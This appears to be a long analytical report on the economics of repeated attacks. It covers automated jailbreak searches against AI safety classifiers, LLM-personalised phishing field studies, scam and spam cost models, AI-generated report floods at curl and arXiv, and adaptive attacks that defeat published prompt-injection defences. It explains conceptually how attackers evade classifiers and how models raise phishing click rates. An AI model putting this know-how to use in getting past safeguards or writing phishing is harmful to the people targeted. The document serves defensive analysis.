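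How much the need for expertise should count is still an open question. In July 2026 Anthropic proposed a scale for rating jailbreaks that help with cyberattacks. One of its four measures is how easily an attacker could obtain the technique. A jailbreak that takes months of specialist work scores zero on this measure, while one that is already public gets the maximum score. Another measure is how much effort the jailbreak takes to use once the attacker has it. If Anthropic applied the same approach to biology, an automated search could score low on ease of obtaining it and high on ease of use, and its rating would rise if the method leaked.

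### What withholding feedback buys

Returning only yes or no rules out the easiest attacks. Many automated attacks on language models need a classifier's scores or access to the model's internal calculations. AISI's method worked without either, but it needed hundreds of thousands of queries and months of expert work. Hiding scores is therefore a useful defence for a provider facing mostly unskilled attackers, and it barely affects honest users.

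The benefit of withholding reasons is less certain. A chatbot that explains why it refused may help an attacker rewrite the request. In Franco's tests in *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models*, searches that used a model's replies did better than fixed disguises. But many of the successful searches against Fable 5 needed only their first step, when there was little feedback to use, so better wording may have mattered more than information from the refusals. Vague refusals also leave honest users unsure what went wrong.

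A defender could go further and deliberately give some wrong answers. Lowd and Meek considered this for spam filters and concluded that an attacker could average out the errors. Suppose a filter gives the wrong answer 20% of the time, independently on each attempt. An attacker who submits every candidate 11 times and takes the majority answer will be wrong about 1% of the time. This makes the search 11 times as long, but the filter also blocks a fifth of all legitimate messages. Davies and colleagues did not test their search on classifiers whose answers vary a lot.

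The yes or no itself is harder to hide. People who use a chatbot have to see whether it answered them, and an attacker sees the same thing. An email filter's decision is easier to hide, because a sender doesn't normally learn whether a message reached the inbox or the spam folder. To find out, a spammer needs an account behind the same filter, which is easy to get with a public email service and much harder inside a company. Even without feedback, Lowd and Meek's guesses got half of the blocked spam through with 112 to 149 added words.

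Withholding scores also forces an attacker to send far more queries, which the provider can see. This helps only if somebody looks at the queries together, since each one may look like an ordinary blocked request. Withholding scores doesn't help when attackers can run the filter on their own computers, as Xu and colleagues did, because attackers can then read the scores directly and fail as often as they like without the defender finding out.

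## Does the strategy work on people? What phishing data show

People who receive phishing emails also show the attacker whether an attempt worked, by clicking the link or ignoring it. But the attacker can't send one person 800,000 drafts, so they have to spread the attempts over many people or over months. The per-attempt success rate p is then the click rate, the share of delivered emails whose link the recipient clicks.

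A language model could raise the click rate by writing each recipient a different email based on public information about them (spear phishing). Researchers have measured the effect of this personalisation in field experiments, but have hardly measured the effect of selecting among drafts.

### Personalised emails at a German university

Czybik, Kouam and colleagues (2026), in *A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models*, report an experiment on 7,741 employees of the Technical University of Braunschweig. They searched the web for each employee's email address and found public information linked to 4,010 of them. For 3,310 of these people, a chain of small open models summarised the search results, chose a plausible invented sender and wrote an email, such as a conference invitation. For another 100, a senior security researcher did the same work by hand, with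 five minutes for research and two for writing.

Everyone else received a generic email, either a password-reset message based on a template from the university's earlier phishing exercises or a survey invitation written by GPT-4o.

| Email | Delivered | Clicked | Click rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generic, from the old template | 1,918 | 79 | 4.1% |
| Generic, written by a model | 1,735 | 65 | 3.7% |
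| Personalised by models | 3,177 | 330 | 10.4% |
| Personalised by a person | 99 | 24 | 24.2% |

The two generic emails together had a click rate of 3.9%. The published rate for machine-personalised emails is 10.0%, but that is clicks divided by emails sent, while the other rates are clicks divided by emails delivered. The rate for human-personalised emails is based on only 24 clicks, so the true rate could plausibly be between 17% and 34%.

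Czybik and colleagues give two multiples that are easy to confuse. The 2.74 figure compares all personalised emails, including those written by hand, with all generic ones (10.8% against 3.9%). The 2.4 figure compares the researcher's emails with the models' (24.2% against 10.0%). The models' emails outperformed generic phishing by a factor of about 2.6, which neither figure measures.

Even a factor of 2.6 is probably too high, because only employees with public information could receive a personalised email, while most generic emails went to employees without any. The researchers also sent generic emails to 600 people who had public information. Of the 547 emails that arrived, 32 (5.9%) got a click. Compared with that group, machine personalisation raised the click rate by a factor of 1.8 (95% confidence interval about 1.25 to 2.5).

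The topic of the email also changed, and academics in general may click more often on a conference invitation than on a password reset. The factor of 1.8 therefore measures the combined effect of personal details, a fitting sender and a different topic.

More information about the target did not make the models' emails more effective. People with the longest profiles clicked on 6.3% of the personalised emails, compared with 12.7% for those with the shortest. Both groups clicked on about 5.5% of the generic emails, so people with long profiles don't seem to have been more careful in general. Czybik and colleagues suggest that the models paraphrased long profiles and lost the concrete details that make an email convincing, but this explanation is tentative because the differences they measured in the finished emails were small.

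The cost figures don't match either. The detailed calculation adds $20 for web searches to about $100 for 50 hours on a rented graphics processor, for a total of about $120 for 4,010 emails, or 3 cents each. The paper's introduction instead gives $150 for 3,310 people, or 4.5 cents each. The detailed calculation is the better guide, though it leaves out labour and the cost of sending.

The university had warned its staff a week earlier that an exercise was coming, which probably lowered the click rates. It had also set its spam filter to let the emails through. This may have raised the click rates only slightly, since the filter flagged just one of 3,949 emails when the researchers tested it.

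Czybik and colleagues expect better models to do better, and treat the researcher's 24.2% as an upper bound on what those models might achieve. The experiment doesn't establish that limit. The researcher had seven minutes per email, and a model could exceed what one person manages in that time.

### The claim that AI gets 54% and people get 12%

The most widely repeated number in this field comes from a much smaller experiment. Heiding, Lermen and colleagues, in *Evaluating large language models’ ability to automate spear phishing* (2026), divided 101 volunteers from universities into four groups. People clicked on 12% of generic emails, 54% of emails written by human experts, 54% of fully automated emails and 56% of automated emails that a person had checked and sometimes edited. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote the automated emails.

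Industry reports have reduced this to "AI 54%, human 12%". They leave out the group that received emails written by human experts, which also had a result of 54%, and relabel the generic group as the human one. The researchers took the text of the generic email from spam in their own inboxes and reworded it until email programs stopped blocking it.

The difference between 12% and 54% is therefore mainly a difference between generic and targeted emails. It doesn't show how much better a model writes than a person. To measure that, researchers would have to give both the same information about the same kind of recipient and ask for the same kind of email.

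In the study by Heiding and colleagues, the experts' emails described a single cross-disciplinary research project that would suit many recipients, while the model wrote about each person's own work. In the Braunschweig study, where the human author also wrote to each person individually, the human emails got more than twice as many clicks as the machine's. But the models there were small enough to run on a single graphics processor. The two studies therefore don't show whether a leading model matches a careful human author.

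With about 25 people in each group, chance could also hide a large difference. The percentages correspond to 13 clicks from 24 people for the experts' emails and 14 from 26 for the automated ones, and either true rate could plausibly be from about 35% to 72%. A fault expanded the links in 11 of the experts' 24 emails, and those emails had a click rate of 72%, so the other 13 must have had a rate of about 38%. Nobody knows whether the fault caused the extra clicks.

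Recruitment explains much of the gap between 54% here and 10% in Braunschweig. Heiding and colleagues told participants to expect targeted marketing emails, paid them with a $5 gift card or a donation, and asked for their university and field of work beforehand. A criminal writing to strangers has none of these advantages. The ratio between the groups is more informative than either group's click rate, but that ratio, 4.5, depends on three clicks in the generic group.

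### Larger tests of machine-written emails

Czybik and colleagues summarise three larger field studies of machine-written emails that were not personalised. Weinz and colleagues tested 36,699 participants in several organisations and found click rates above 30%, particularly in smaller companies. The machine-written emails beat traditional ones in only some cases. Sniegowski tested 23,743 participants and found that the output of specially trained models often seemed more credible. Bethany and colleagues tested 9,129 participants at a university, using emails that appeared to come from inside the organisation, and found that emails written by a model could match those written by people.

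These results match those for the two generic emails in Braunschweig, where the model's version did no better than the old template. A model can write a generic phishing email about as well as a person can, which saves the phisher time and removes language mistakes. The large increases in click rate appear when the email is targeted.

### What happens when the emails keep coming

Phishers can also retry on the same people. For *Phishing in Organizations*, Lain, Kostiainen and Čapkun (2021) sent eight simulated phishing emails to each of 14,733 employees of a large company over 15 months. People clicked on 5.7% of the emails, but 32% of the employees clicked at least once. A quarter of all the employees did something dangerous at least once, such as entering a password or enabling macros (small programs inside a document).

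*Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice* (Ho, Mirian and colleagues, 2025) found a steeper rise among 19,789 employees of UC San Diego Health, a California hospital system. The share who had clicked a phishing link at least once rose from 9.7% after the first month's email to 56% after eight months.

If every employee were equally likely to click on each email, the formula for repeated attempts would predict how many click at least once. The table compares that prediction with the results.

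| Study | Emails per person | Average click rate | Predicted to click at least once | Clicked at least once |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lain and colleagues | 8 | 5.7% | 37% | 32% |
| Ho and colleagues | about 7.5 | 12.7% | 64% | 56% |

In both studies fewer people clicked than predicted, as we would expect if some people are more susceptible than others. In Lain and colleagues' study, part of the shortfall arose because two-thirds of the employees saw warnings on the emails, and allowing for this lowers the prediction to about 35%. In the hospital study, 3.5% of employees clicked at least four times, whereas about 1% would have done so if everyone had been equally susceptible.

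Over eight emails, the differences between people slow the phisher only a little. The hospital result also gives no sign of a large group that phishing can't reach. Many people who clicked in the later months had ignored several earlier emails, so ignoring earlier emails was weak evidence that someone would resist later ones.

Pistachio's *A Year of Phishing Behaviour in SMB and Mid-Market Organisations* adds data from smaller companies. Pistachio sells phishing exercises and sent 2.47 million simulated emails in a year, but its findings cover only the 123,692 users at the 648 organisations with a complete record. Between 26% and 41% of employees clicked at least once, depending on the department. Technical knowledge offered limited protection, since 29% of IT staff clicked.

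### Training, warnings and choice of story

Most organisations respond to clicks with training. Usually, anyone who clicks on a simulated phishing email immediately sees a page about how to spot phishing. Lain and colleagues gave this training to a random half of the employees and found that it increased clicks. The trained group clicked 3,593 times, compared with 3,087 for the untrained group. In a later questionnaire, 43% of those who remembered the page said it had made them feel safe. The training was voluntary, and the researchers did not test a compulsory version.

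Ho and colleagues found a small benefit from training. Averaged over their ten emails, employees in the training groups clicked 1.7 percentage points less often than those in an untrained control group. Most people hardly looked at the material, and more than half of the training sessions ended within ten seconds. Annual security courses made no detectable difference.

Companies that sell training report far larger effects. KnowBe4 (2026) reports a 79% fall in susceptibility after a year, based on 42 million simulated emails. But a fall over time can have other causes. Pogorelec (2026) points out in *Companies may be measuring phishing resilience the wrong way* that employees can learn to recognise familiar test templates without getting better at spotting unfamiliar attacks. The tests may also get easier. A randomised trial removes both problems because trained and untrained employees receive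 the same emails. The hospital's 1.7 points are therefore better evidence of what training achieves.

Warnings worked much better. Lain and colleagues added a notice to the top of some simulated emails saying that the email looked suspicious. Employees without warnings clicked 3,964 times. Groups of the same size clicked 1,427 times with a short warning and 1,289 times with a detailed one, or about two-thirds less. The experiment probably overstates the benefit, because the company put these warnings only on its simulated emails. In ordinary use, legitimate emails would sometimes carry them too, and people might learn to ignore them.

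In the hospital study, the story in the email affected the click rate more than any training did. A message about resetting an Outlook password got clicks from 1.8% of recipients, while one about a change in holiday policy got clicks from 30.8%. Even an email on a similar subject to holiday policy, enrolling for benefits, got clicks from 7.6%, a quarter of the holiday rate. An attacker can therefore gain far more by changing the story than the defender gains from the training that Ho and colleagues tested.

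### When one click is enough

Some attackers need only one person in an organisation to click, because one infected computer or stolen password gives them a starting point for reaching other systems. The table applies the formula for repeated attempts to the published rates from Braunschweig, treating each recipient as an independent attempt.

| Recipients | Generic (3.9%) | Personalised by models (10.0%) | Personalised by a person (24.2%) |
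|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.9% | 10.0% | 24.2% |
| 10 | 33% | 65% | 94% |
| 30 | 70% | 96% | over 99.9% |
| 100 | 98% | over 99.99% | over 99.99% |

With ten recipients, machine personalisation doubles the attacker's chance of getting at least one click. With 100, it hardly matters, because a generic email will almost certainly get one. Even the weakest email in the hospital study, with a click rate of 1.8%, would have an 84% chance.

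Assuming independence makes these numbers somewhat too high. Recipients of the same generic email see the same flaws, and one suspicious recipient can warn the rest of the office. If the email's story makes no sense at a particular company, it may fail on everyone there.

A click also does not always give the attacker a foothold. The victim may close the page, and a stolen password is useless on an account that accepts only a passkey, a login credential tied to the genuine website. If one click in ten gives the attacker a foothold, the chance of at least one foothold among 100 recipients is 32% for generic emails and 63% for machine-personalised ones. These figures are almost the same as the chances of at least one click among ten recipients. Email quality matters more to the attacker when an organisation is better at limiting the damage from a click.

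The value of a better email therefore depends on the crime. A gang that wants to get into any large company may succeed with a mediocre email if it reaches enough people. A fraudster impersonating a chief executive to one particular accountant has only one target, so doubling p doubles the chance of success. Someone stealing from individuals also gains in proportion to p, however many people receive the email, because each additional victim brings in more money.

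Better emails also let the gang write to fewer people. To have a 95% chance of at least one click, it needs 76 recipients at a 3.9% click rate but only 29 at 10%. Each recipient might report the email, so a shorter list gives the defender fewer chances to discover the attack.

### How quickly people report

Lain and colleagues gave employees a button for reporting suspicious emails. Employees reported about 9% of the simulated ones, more than they clicked on. About 10% of the reports arrived within five minutes of delivery, 20% within 15 minutes and 30–40% within half an hour. The reporting rate did not fall during the 15-month study.

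The researchers estimate that if a phisher wrote to 100 people at a company, 8 to 25 of them would report the message, and there is a high probability that at least one would do so in the first five minutes. If each report independently has a 10% chance of arriving within five minutes, the probability of at least one is 57% with 8 reports and 93% with 25. Within half an hour, at least one report is very likely in either case.

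An early report can protect people who haven't opened the email yet, but it can't undo a click, so it does more against a phisher who wants hundreds of victims than against one who needs only one. Its value also depends on how fast the security team acts. At some companies, a third of the reports about genuine emails that weren't part of the exercise would be too many to check by hand, but here an automated second check left staff only about 1.5 emails a day to examine.

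In the final five months, similarity searches based on employees' reports uncovered 252 real phishing campaigns with 28,830 emails. A single report can expose other copies, though personalisation makes them harder to find. In Braunschweig the wording differed from email to email, but the attackers reused sender names, which Czybik and colleagues note could have served as a reliable signal.

In Pistachio's data, reports per click rose from 1.3 at the three-month stage to 1.8 at twelve months. But reports fell by 19% between the sixth and twelfth months, and the ratio kept rising only because clicks fell by 27%. Pogorelec notes that the stages compare overlapping groups rather than following the same people.

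### Do criminals test different versions?

Criminals test malicious software on copies of security products, as AVCheck's customers did before police closed the service. It is much less certain whether they also compare different wordings on real people.

Part of the evidence is that phishing campaigns are often short, as Gmail's data show. KnowBe4's *月20億件のフィッシング*, a Japanese summary of Microsoft figures, mentions one in 2026 that targeted 42,000 companies in under three hours. Campaigns could be short because phishers try a version briefly and drop it, but also because they change the wording to stop filters from recognising copies, or because filters block the campaign.

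A 2025 study by Columbia University and Barracuda, an email security company, examined machine-written spam, which is relevant to how attackers generate emails rather than how they select them. Finding that a model wrote an email, or that many emails are rewordings of one another, is evidence that attackers generate candidates with little effort. Evidence of selection would have to show what attackers did after sending them. Records from a seized server, for example, might show that the sender tracked clicks for each version and then sent more of the successful ones.

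The total amount of phishing doesn't show whether the strategy works either. APWG's *Phishing Activity Trends Report* counts 3.8 million attacks in 2025, barely more than the 3.76 million in 2024. Easier writing has therefore not produced an obvious surge in that count, though some mail systems stop users from forwarding phishing emails to APWG. A phisher who selects the most convincing emails might also send fewer of them.

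Comparing versions of a phishing email is technically easy. Heiding and colleagues built a tool that gives each recipient a unique link, records who clicks, and can use the results to revise its instructions. But their experiment compared four kinds of email and did not measure whether the tool improved from one round to the next.

### What selection could add

The hospital study gives a rough idea of what a phisher could gain by choosing among stories. If 5,000 people responded to the ten emails as the hospital's employees did, sending each email to a tenth of them would produce about 630 clicks. A phisher could instead test each email on 50 people and send the most successful one to the remaining 4,500. The test would very probably pick one of the two strongest emails, bringing the total to between 1,300 and 1,450 clicks.

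That would more than double clicks, a gain at least as large as that from machine personalisation in Braunschweig. However, the test would reach 500 people. If 9% of them reported the email, as in Lain and colleagues' study, the defender would have about 45 reports before the main mailing began. A phisher could avoid this by testing at one company and attacking another, but a different story might work best at the second company.

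Small differences are much harder to detect. If one version has a click rate of 10% and another 12%, a tester needs about 3,800 recipients for each version to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the 5% significance level. For the hospital's emails about benefits and holidays, about 40 recipients each would be enough. A phisher can accept weaker evidence, but with only 100 recipients each, the 12% version would come out ahead only about two times in three. A phisher can therefore use real clicks to find a good story, but they are a poor way to refine its wording unless the recipient list is very long.

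Personalisation makes this testing harder still. An email about one scientist's latest project can't be tried on someone else first. The phisher can compare general approaches, such as invitations and requests for help, but choosing among drafts for a particular person requires a proxy for that person's response. The experiments that used a reward model to select replies measured changes of opinion, so they don't show how well a reward model would predict clicks.

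Phishing studies contain almost no evidence on whether choosing among several drafts helps. In Braunschweig, the researchers picked GPT-4o's generic email from three drafts because it fitted their design best, and it did no better than the old template. They didn't send the other two drafts, so nobody can tell whether the choice helped.

A direct test would have a model write several drafts for each recipient under the same instructions. A random half of the recipients would get the draft that a proxy ranked highest, and the rest would get a draft picked at random. If selection raised the click rate from 10% to 12%, detecting the difference reliably would require about 7,700 people, as many as in the entire Braunschweig study.

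## What does a retry cost, and who pays?

If each attempt costs c and succeeds with probability p, an attacker needs 1/p attempts on average for one success, at a cost of c/p. Developing the attack adds a fixed cost F, which the attacker can spread over K successes. Turning a success into gain costs a further d, such as the cut an accomplice takes for moving stolen money.

cost per success = c/p + F/K + d

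An attack is profitable only if a success is worth more than this total. The automated search against Anthropic's classifiers cost about $330 in queries, but it also took months of expert work. If we assume that work cost $100,000, the development cost per answer would be $10,000 for an attacker who wanted ten answers and ten cents for one who wanted a million.

### How much cheaper generation helps

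The cost of an attempt, c, includes generating a candidate and may also include accounts, servers to deliver messages, and people to check results. Each attempt also risks exposure, which can lead to the attacker losing an account or being arrested.

Generation has become much cheaper. Roodman and Bye, writing for the research group Epoch AI, estimate that the price of a given level of AI performance has fallen about 13-fold a year (*AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, 2026). In January 2025, OpenAI's o3 could score 75% on an exam in PhD-level science for about $0.30 a question. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna matched that score for $0.0004 a question.

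The price of reaching a given level of performance falls fastest when that level is new, by about 75-fold a year. Two years later, it falls by 4.7-fold a year. Attackers who depend on recently developed abilities therefore have the most to gain from waiting. These estimates come from tests of mathematics, science and games, which Roodman and Bye call an imperfect proxy for what AI costs in the market. The price of a convincing email or a reworded request may have fallen at a different rate.

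Cheaper generation lowers only the generation part of an attempt's cost. If an attempt costs two cents, one for generation and one for everything else, a 13-fold fall in the price of generation lowers the total to about 1.08 cents. Even free generation would only halve the cost of the attempts, and the attacker could save as much by doubling p.

### Spam before language models

Sending email was nearly free long before language models could write it, yet spammers' profits were limited. *Spamalytics* (2008), by Kanich, Kreibich and colleagues, measures the conversion rate of spam, the probability that an unsolicited email leads to a sale. They tracked part of the spam sent by Storm, a network of hijacked computers. Their largest sample was nearly 350 million emails advertising a pharmacy.

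Buytaert, in a blog post also called *Spamalytics*, cites a BBC report on the results that gives a rate of one sale per 12.5 million emails, or about 28 sales from the whole sample. The post also puts the annual revenue of big spam networks at more than $3.5 million. Assuming each sale brought in $100, earning that much would take 35,000 sales and about 440 billion emails.

At $100 per sale, a million emails bring in $8, so the spammer loses money if each one costs more than 0.0008 cents to send. Personalisation would be far too expensive at that conversion rate. The machine-personalised emails in the Braunschweig study cost about three cents each, or $30,000 per million. They got about 1.8 times as many clicks, and if sales rose in proportion, a million would bring in about $14.

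Cheaper models alone would not close this gap. Web searches accounted for about half a cent of the three cents spent on each email, so a million emails would still cost about $5,000 if the writing were free. Spammers selling pills also had little to save on writing, because they could send the same text to millions of people.

A crime that brings in more per victim needs far fewer successes to break even. If a success is worth $1,000 and an attempt costs three cents, the attacker breaks even with one success per about 33,000 emails, before development and other costs. Cheap generation therefore matters most for attacks that used to need individual attention and that pay well when they work.

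### Herley's argument about implausible emails

Some attacks also require work after a target responds. In an advance-fee fraud, a scammer promises a fortune and then persuades the victim to pay invented fees to receive it. Someone who replies but never pays wastes the scammer's time.

In *Why Do Nigerian Scammers Say They are From Nigeria?*, Herley (2012) treats people who reply to a scam email but later become suspicious as the attacker's false positives. Herley argues that the scammer benefits from a far-fetched story that puts off nearly everyone, including many of these people, because the few who still reply are more likely to pay.

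The table shows how this could work for a million emails. All the numbers are assumptions, and each victim pays $2,000.

| | Plausible email | Implausible email |
|---|---|---|
| People who reply | 1,000 | 50 |
| People who pay | 5 | 3 |
| Profit if handling a reply costs $20 | −$10,000 | $5,000 |
| Profit if handling a reply costs $0.20 | $9,800 | $5,990 |

When a person has to handle each reply, the implausible email earns more despite finding fewer victims. When a language model handles each reply for 20 cents, the plausible email earns more. The two are equally profitable when handling a reply costs about $4.20.

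Herley's argument also implies that a scammer should choose between drafts by comparing profits after the cost of handling replies, which takes much longer than counting replies. A scammer who kept the draft with the most replies would pick the plausible email in both cases and lose money when labour is expensive. Counting the people who pay would lead to the same choice, because the plausible email also attracts more of them.

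Herley also shows that as viable victims become rarer, the share of them that an attacker can profitably pursue drops sharply. Automated conversation weakens this limit by lowering the cost of each reply. At $20 per reply, the scammer in the example breaks even with one payer per 100 replies. Cutting the cost to 20 cents lowers the break-even rate to one in 10,000.

*Why do scammers persist in saying they are from Nigeria?*, an online commentary, objects to the whole explanation because Herley has no data on which emails persuade victims. Perhaps inexperienced scammers send most of the Nigerian emails because the format is easy to copy, while a smaller number of better emails earn more.

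Better emails from scammers who use AI wouldn't settle this disagreement, because both explanations predict them. In Herley's argument, the emails improve because handling replies has become cheaper. In the rival explanation, they improve because beginners can now produce good writing. Records linking each version of an email to replies, hours of labour and payments would be much stronger evidence.

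AI saves scammers much of the work of writing messages and some of the work of talking to people who reply. It does less to lower the cost of receiving stolen money, and it can't make a sceptical person pay. Recipients can still report the message, and a plausible email that attracts 20 times as many replies may also reach more people who will alert a bank or the police.

Recent data don't show a large overall increase in harm to individuals. Edelman's *US adults are no more likely to face cyber incidents* compares Epoch AI polls from June and September 2026 and finds no detectable rise. Three months is a short period, though, and the polls didn't cover companies.

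Published reports, however, show an increase. *AI Hacking Incidents* (2026), a public database, lists 80 attacks in 2025 with stated or credibly suspected AI use, and 177 in 2026 up to November 17. Its compilers warn that they count only attacks that people noticed and wrote up. Increased interest in AI could therefore explain part of the rise.

### What a stricter filter costs

A defender pays to screen every item, including legitimate ones. Each missed attack can cause damage, and each false positive blocks a legitimate user's message, denies them an answer or makes them spend time complaining.

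Suppose a filter screens one million items, of which 0.1% are malicious. Assume that a lenient setting catches 90% of the malicious items and wrongly blocks 0.1% of the legitimate ones, while a strict setting catches 99% but wrongly blocks 2%.

| | Lenient setting | Strict setting |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious items blocked, out of 1,000 | 900 | 990 |
| Malicious items missed | 100 | 10 |
| Legitimate items blocked, out of 999,000 | 999 | 19,980 |
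| Share of blocked items that are malicious | 47% | 4.7% |

The strict setting stops 90 more attacks and blocks 18,981 more legitimate items, or about 211 for every extra attack stopped. Leaving aside the cost of checking blocked items, the strict setting is worthwhile only if missing an attack does more than 211 times as much harm as blocking a legitimate item. That could easily be true of dangerous biological instructions, but it is unlikely for unwanted advertising.

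Human review can reduce the harm from false positives, but at two minutes per blocked item, staff would need about 63 hours to check them all under the lenient setting and 699 hours under the strict one. They would spend most of that time on legitimate items.

Retries make the comparison worse for the defender. The strict setting lowers the attacker's success rate per attempt from 10% to 1%. If attackers respond by sending 10,000 malicious items instead of 1,000, about 100 get through, as before. At one cent per attempt, the extra 9,000 cost them $90. Legitimate users still lose the additional 18,981 items, and if each loss costs them the equivalent of ten cents, the total is about $1,900.

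Under a stricter threshold, attackers would spend a dollar on attempts for each success instead of ten cents, which may deter those who expect to earn less than a dollar from it. The threshold can therefore stop low-value abuse, but it can also burden legitimate users without stopping more profitable attacks.

A better classifier can avoid some of this trade-off. Pogorelec (2026) reports in *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* that Claude Fable 5.2 blocked 55% fewer requests in early tests, and that Anthropic considers its safeguards as strong as the previous model's. If so, users get the same protection with fewer blocked requests. But the 55% figure covers all blocked requests, so it doesn't directly measure the fall in false positives.

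Cheaper models lower the defender's screening costs as well as the attacker's generation costs, but they don't reduce the harm a false positive does to the person it affects, or the cost of an hour of human review on a difficult case.

### Flooding the reviewers

Submissions can exhaust human reviewers even if the reviewers reject every one. This problem, called flooding, has affected curl, a free data-transfer program that billions of devices use. The project used to run a bug bounty, which paid people who reported real security flaws.

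Stenberg (2025), the founder of curl, wrote in *From suspicion to published curl CVE* that the project's seven-person security team received three or four reports a week. (A CVE is an entry in a public catalogue of security flaws.) Assessing a report could take from a few hours to several days and usually involved several people, even though most reports did not describe a real security problem.

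Language models then made false reports easy to write and slow to disprove. Stenberg's slides, *High volume AI vulnerability reports* (2026), include one that described a nonexistent function and a crash that never happened. The share of reports that identified real vulnerabilities fell from more than 15% in earlier years to less than 5% in 2025. Assuming each report takes six person-hours to assess, the team's work per confirmed vulnerability rose from less than 40 person-hours to more than 120.

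The project asked people to declare whether they had used AI. According to LWN, a news site about free software, this worked for three or four reports before people stopped admitting it. Bans were also weak, because a banned reporter could open a new account the next day. The project ended the bounty in January 2026.

The false reports later mostly stopped, but reports kept arriving in large numbers. In *ignore the slop*, Stenberg (2026) writes that false reports have been "practically gone" since spring 2026 and that most reports are now accurate, although every recent one involved AI. About ten arrived each day during part of October, according to Stenberg's weekly report of October 24. That is roughly 20 times the rate of the year before.

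A better filter for false reports can't solve this problem, because rejecting accurate reports would leave users with known flaws. Even help the project has asked for adds to the work. In November, an Anthropic service that scans open-source software sent curl 45 claimed vulnerabilities in one email, as Stenberg (2026) recounts in *curl on OSS-Scanner*. The service rated 44 low severity and one medium.

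The maintainers have shifted some of the burden to users. Since October 26, curl has asked people to report low- and medium-severity flaws in public so that more volunteers can help. Stenberg (2026), in *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open*, acknowledges that this gives criminals slightly longer to exploit these flaws. Over 90% of submissions in recent years turned out to be below high severity, so most of the work will now happen in public.

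Scientific publishing has a similar problem. Researchers use arXiv to share papers, usually before journal review, and volunteer moderators check the submissions. *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI* (Boboris, 2026) reports that arXiv received 40,363 submissions in September 2026, about twice as many as two years earlier. These generated almost 9,000 support tickets. On October 1, arXiv limited each submitter to two papers a month as a stopgap while it improves moderation.

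Total submissions still rose, to a record 42,152 in October, according to Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026). The cap limits how many papers each submitter can send, so the total can still rise if more people submit. The blogger telescoper (2026) also expects large collaborations to get around the cap by having different co-authors submit. One month's total can't show that the cap failed, because submissions might have risen further without it.

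The cap also delays good papers. Avasthi (2026) objects that rejected papers count towards the limit and that it holds back researchers whom AI has made more productive. Because the limit applies regardless of quality, a researcher with three sound papers has to wait even though someone else can submit two poor ones.

Most of the people sending these papers and bug reports are not attackers. Many have real results or flaws to report, and others have trusted a model's mistaken answer. If a report costs ten cents to generate and takes three hours to assess at $50 an hour, reviewers spend $1,500 for every dollar the sender spends. An attacker could use this imbalance to delay work on a genuine flaw, even if reviewers rejected every false report.

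### Does more investment eventually favour the defender?

As AI becomes cheaper, attackers can make more attempts and defenders can do more screening. *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?* (Garfinkel and Dafoe, 2019) examines how the balance changes when both sides invest more. It uses contest success functions, which relate each side's investment to its chance of winning.

"How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?" models ground invasions and cyberattacks that use undiscovered software flaws. In both models, growing investment favours the attacker when investment is low and the defender when it is high. The paper calls this pattern offensive-then-defensive (OD) scaling.

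A simplified example, not taken from their paper, shows how this can happen with software. Suppose a program has ten flaws, and each side independently finds any given flaw with probability x. The defender repairs every flaw it finds before an attack. The attacker can therefore use a flaw only if the attacker finds it and the defender doesn't, which has probability x(1 − x). The attacker's chance of having at least one usable flaw is

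1 − [1 − x(1 − x)]^10

| Chance that each side finds a given flaw | Chance that the attacker has a usable flaw |
|---|---|
| 1% | 9.5% |
| 10% | 61% |
| 50% | 94% |
| 90% | 61% |
| 99% | 9.5% |

At first, more searching mostly finds flaws that the other side has missed, which helps the attacker. Once both sides find almost every flaw, few remain unrepaired. This holds only if the number of flaws is limited and the defender repairs them as fast as it finds them.

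The search for flaws has recently accelerated. *Disclosed CVEs* (Emberson, 2026) reports that notable organisations disclosed about 1,300 serious flaws in June 2026, roughly 3.5 times the monthly record before Anthropic introduced its Claude Mythos model. This count doesn't establish whether the supply of flaws is running out. Curl's experience also suggests that repairs can lag behind discovery. Stenberg describes an "almost infinite number of combinations" of options that AI can test, though many of the resulting problems have almost no chance of occurring in real use. Dangerous flaws may therefore be limited in number even if minor ones aren't.

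Retries against a filter fit the model less well. An attacker can word a request in practically unlimited ways, so blocking one version may leave many similar ones. A stricter filter can also block more of what legitimate users send, while a software repair usually has little effect on them.

The formula for repeated attempts shows what OD-scaling would require. When p is small, the chance of success is about 1 − e^(−pN), which depends only on the product pN. Suppose both sides increase their investment by the same factor, I. The number of attempts, N, grows by a factor of I, while the defender's work divides p by I^s, where s measures how effectively money improves the filter. The product pN therefore changes by a factor of I^(1−s).

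If pN starts at 0.1, the attacker has about a 10% chance of success. After both sides invest 100 times as much, that chance rises to 63% if s is 0.5, stays the same if s is 1, and falls to 1% if s is 1.5. OD-scaling would require s to start below 1 and rise above it as investment grew.

Diminishing returns would have the opposite effect. A defender can fix obvious mistakes first, but later improvements may require blocking more legitimate items, so s may fall as investment grows. Further investment would then favour the defender only up to a point, after which the attacker would have the advantage. To test this, researchers would have to measure how p changes with spending on real filters at a fixed false positive rate.

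## Which changes to the filter still help against retries?

Some changes to a filter lower p, the per-attempt success rate, for every candidate an attacker might send, while others lower it only for candidates that resemble attacks the defender has already seen. A test on a fixed list of attacks can't distinguish the two, and an attacker who can generate candidates with little effort can try ones that aren't on the list.

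Suppose an attacker can word a request in 20 styles, each of which passes 1% of the time, and the defender trains the filter to block 19 of them completely. If the attacker keeps using all the styles equally, the pass rate p falls from 1% to 0.05%, and the first success takes about 2,000 attempts on average instead of 100. But the attacker then knows which style still works. If they use only that style from then on, p returns to 1%, so the training delays only the first success.

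### Defences built on known attacks

*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) retested 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection. Most had stopped nearly every attack in their designers' tests, which used lists of old attacks or general-purpose search programs not tailored to the defence. Nasr and colleagues instead used adaptive attacks, choosing the method they thought most likely to beat each defence.

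| Kind of defence | How it works | Success of adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting (3 defences) | Adds instructions that keep the model to its task or tell it to refuse | Over 95% on all three |
| Training (3) | Trains the model on examples of attacks | 96% to 100% |
| Filter models (4) | A separate classifier looks for attacks | 71% on one, over 90% on the others |
| Secret checks (2) | Runs a hidden test that an attack should disturb | 95% on one, every test on the other |

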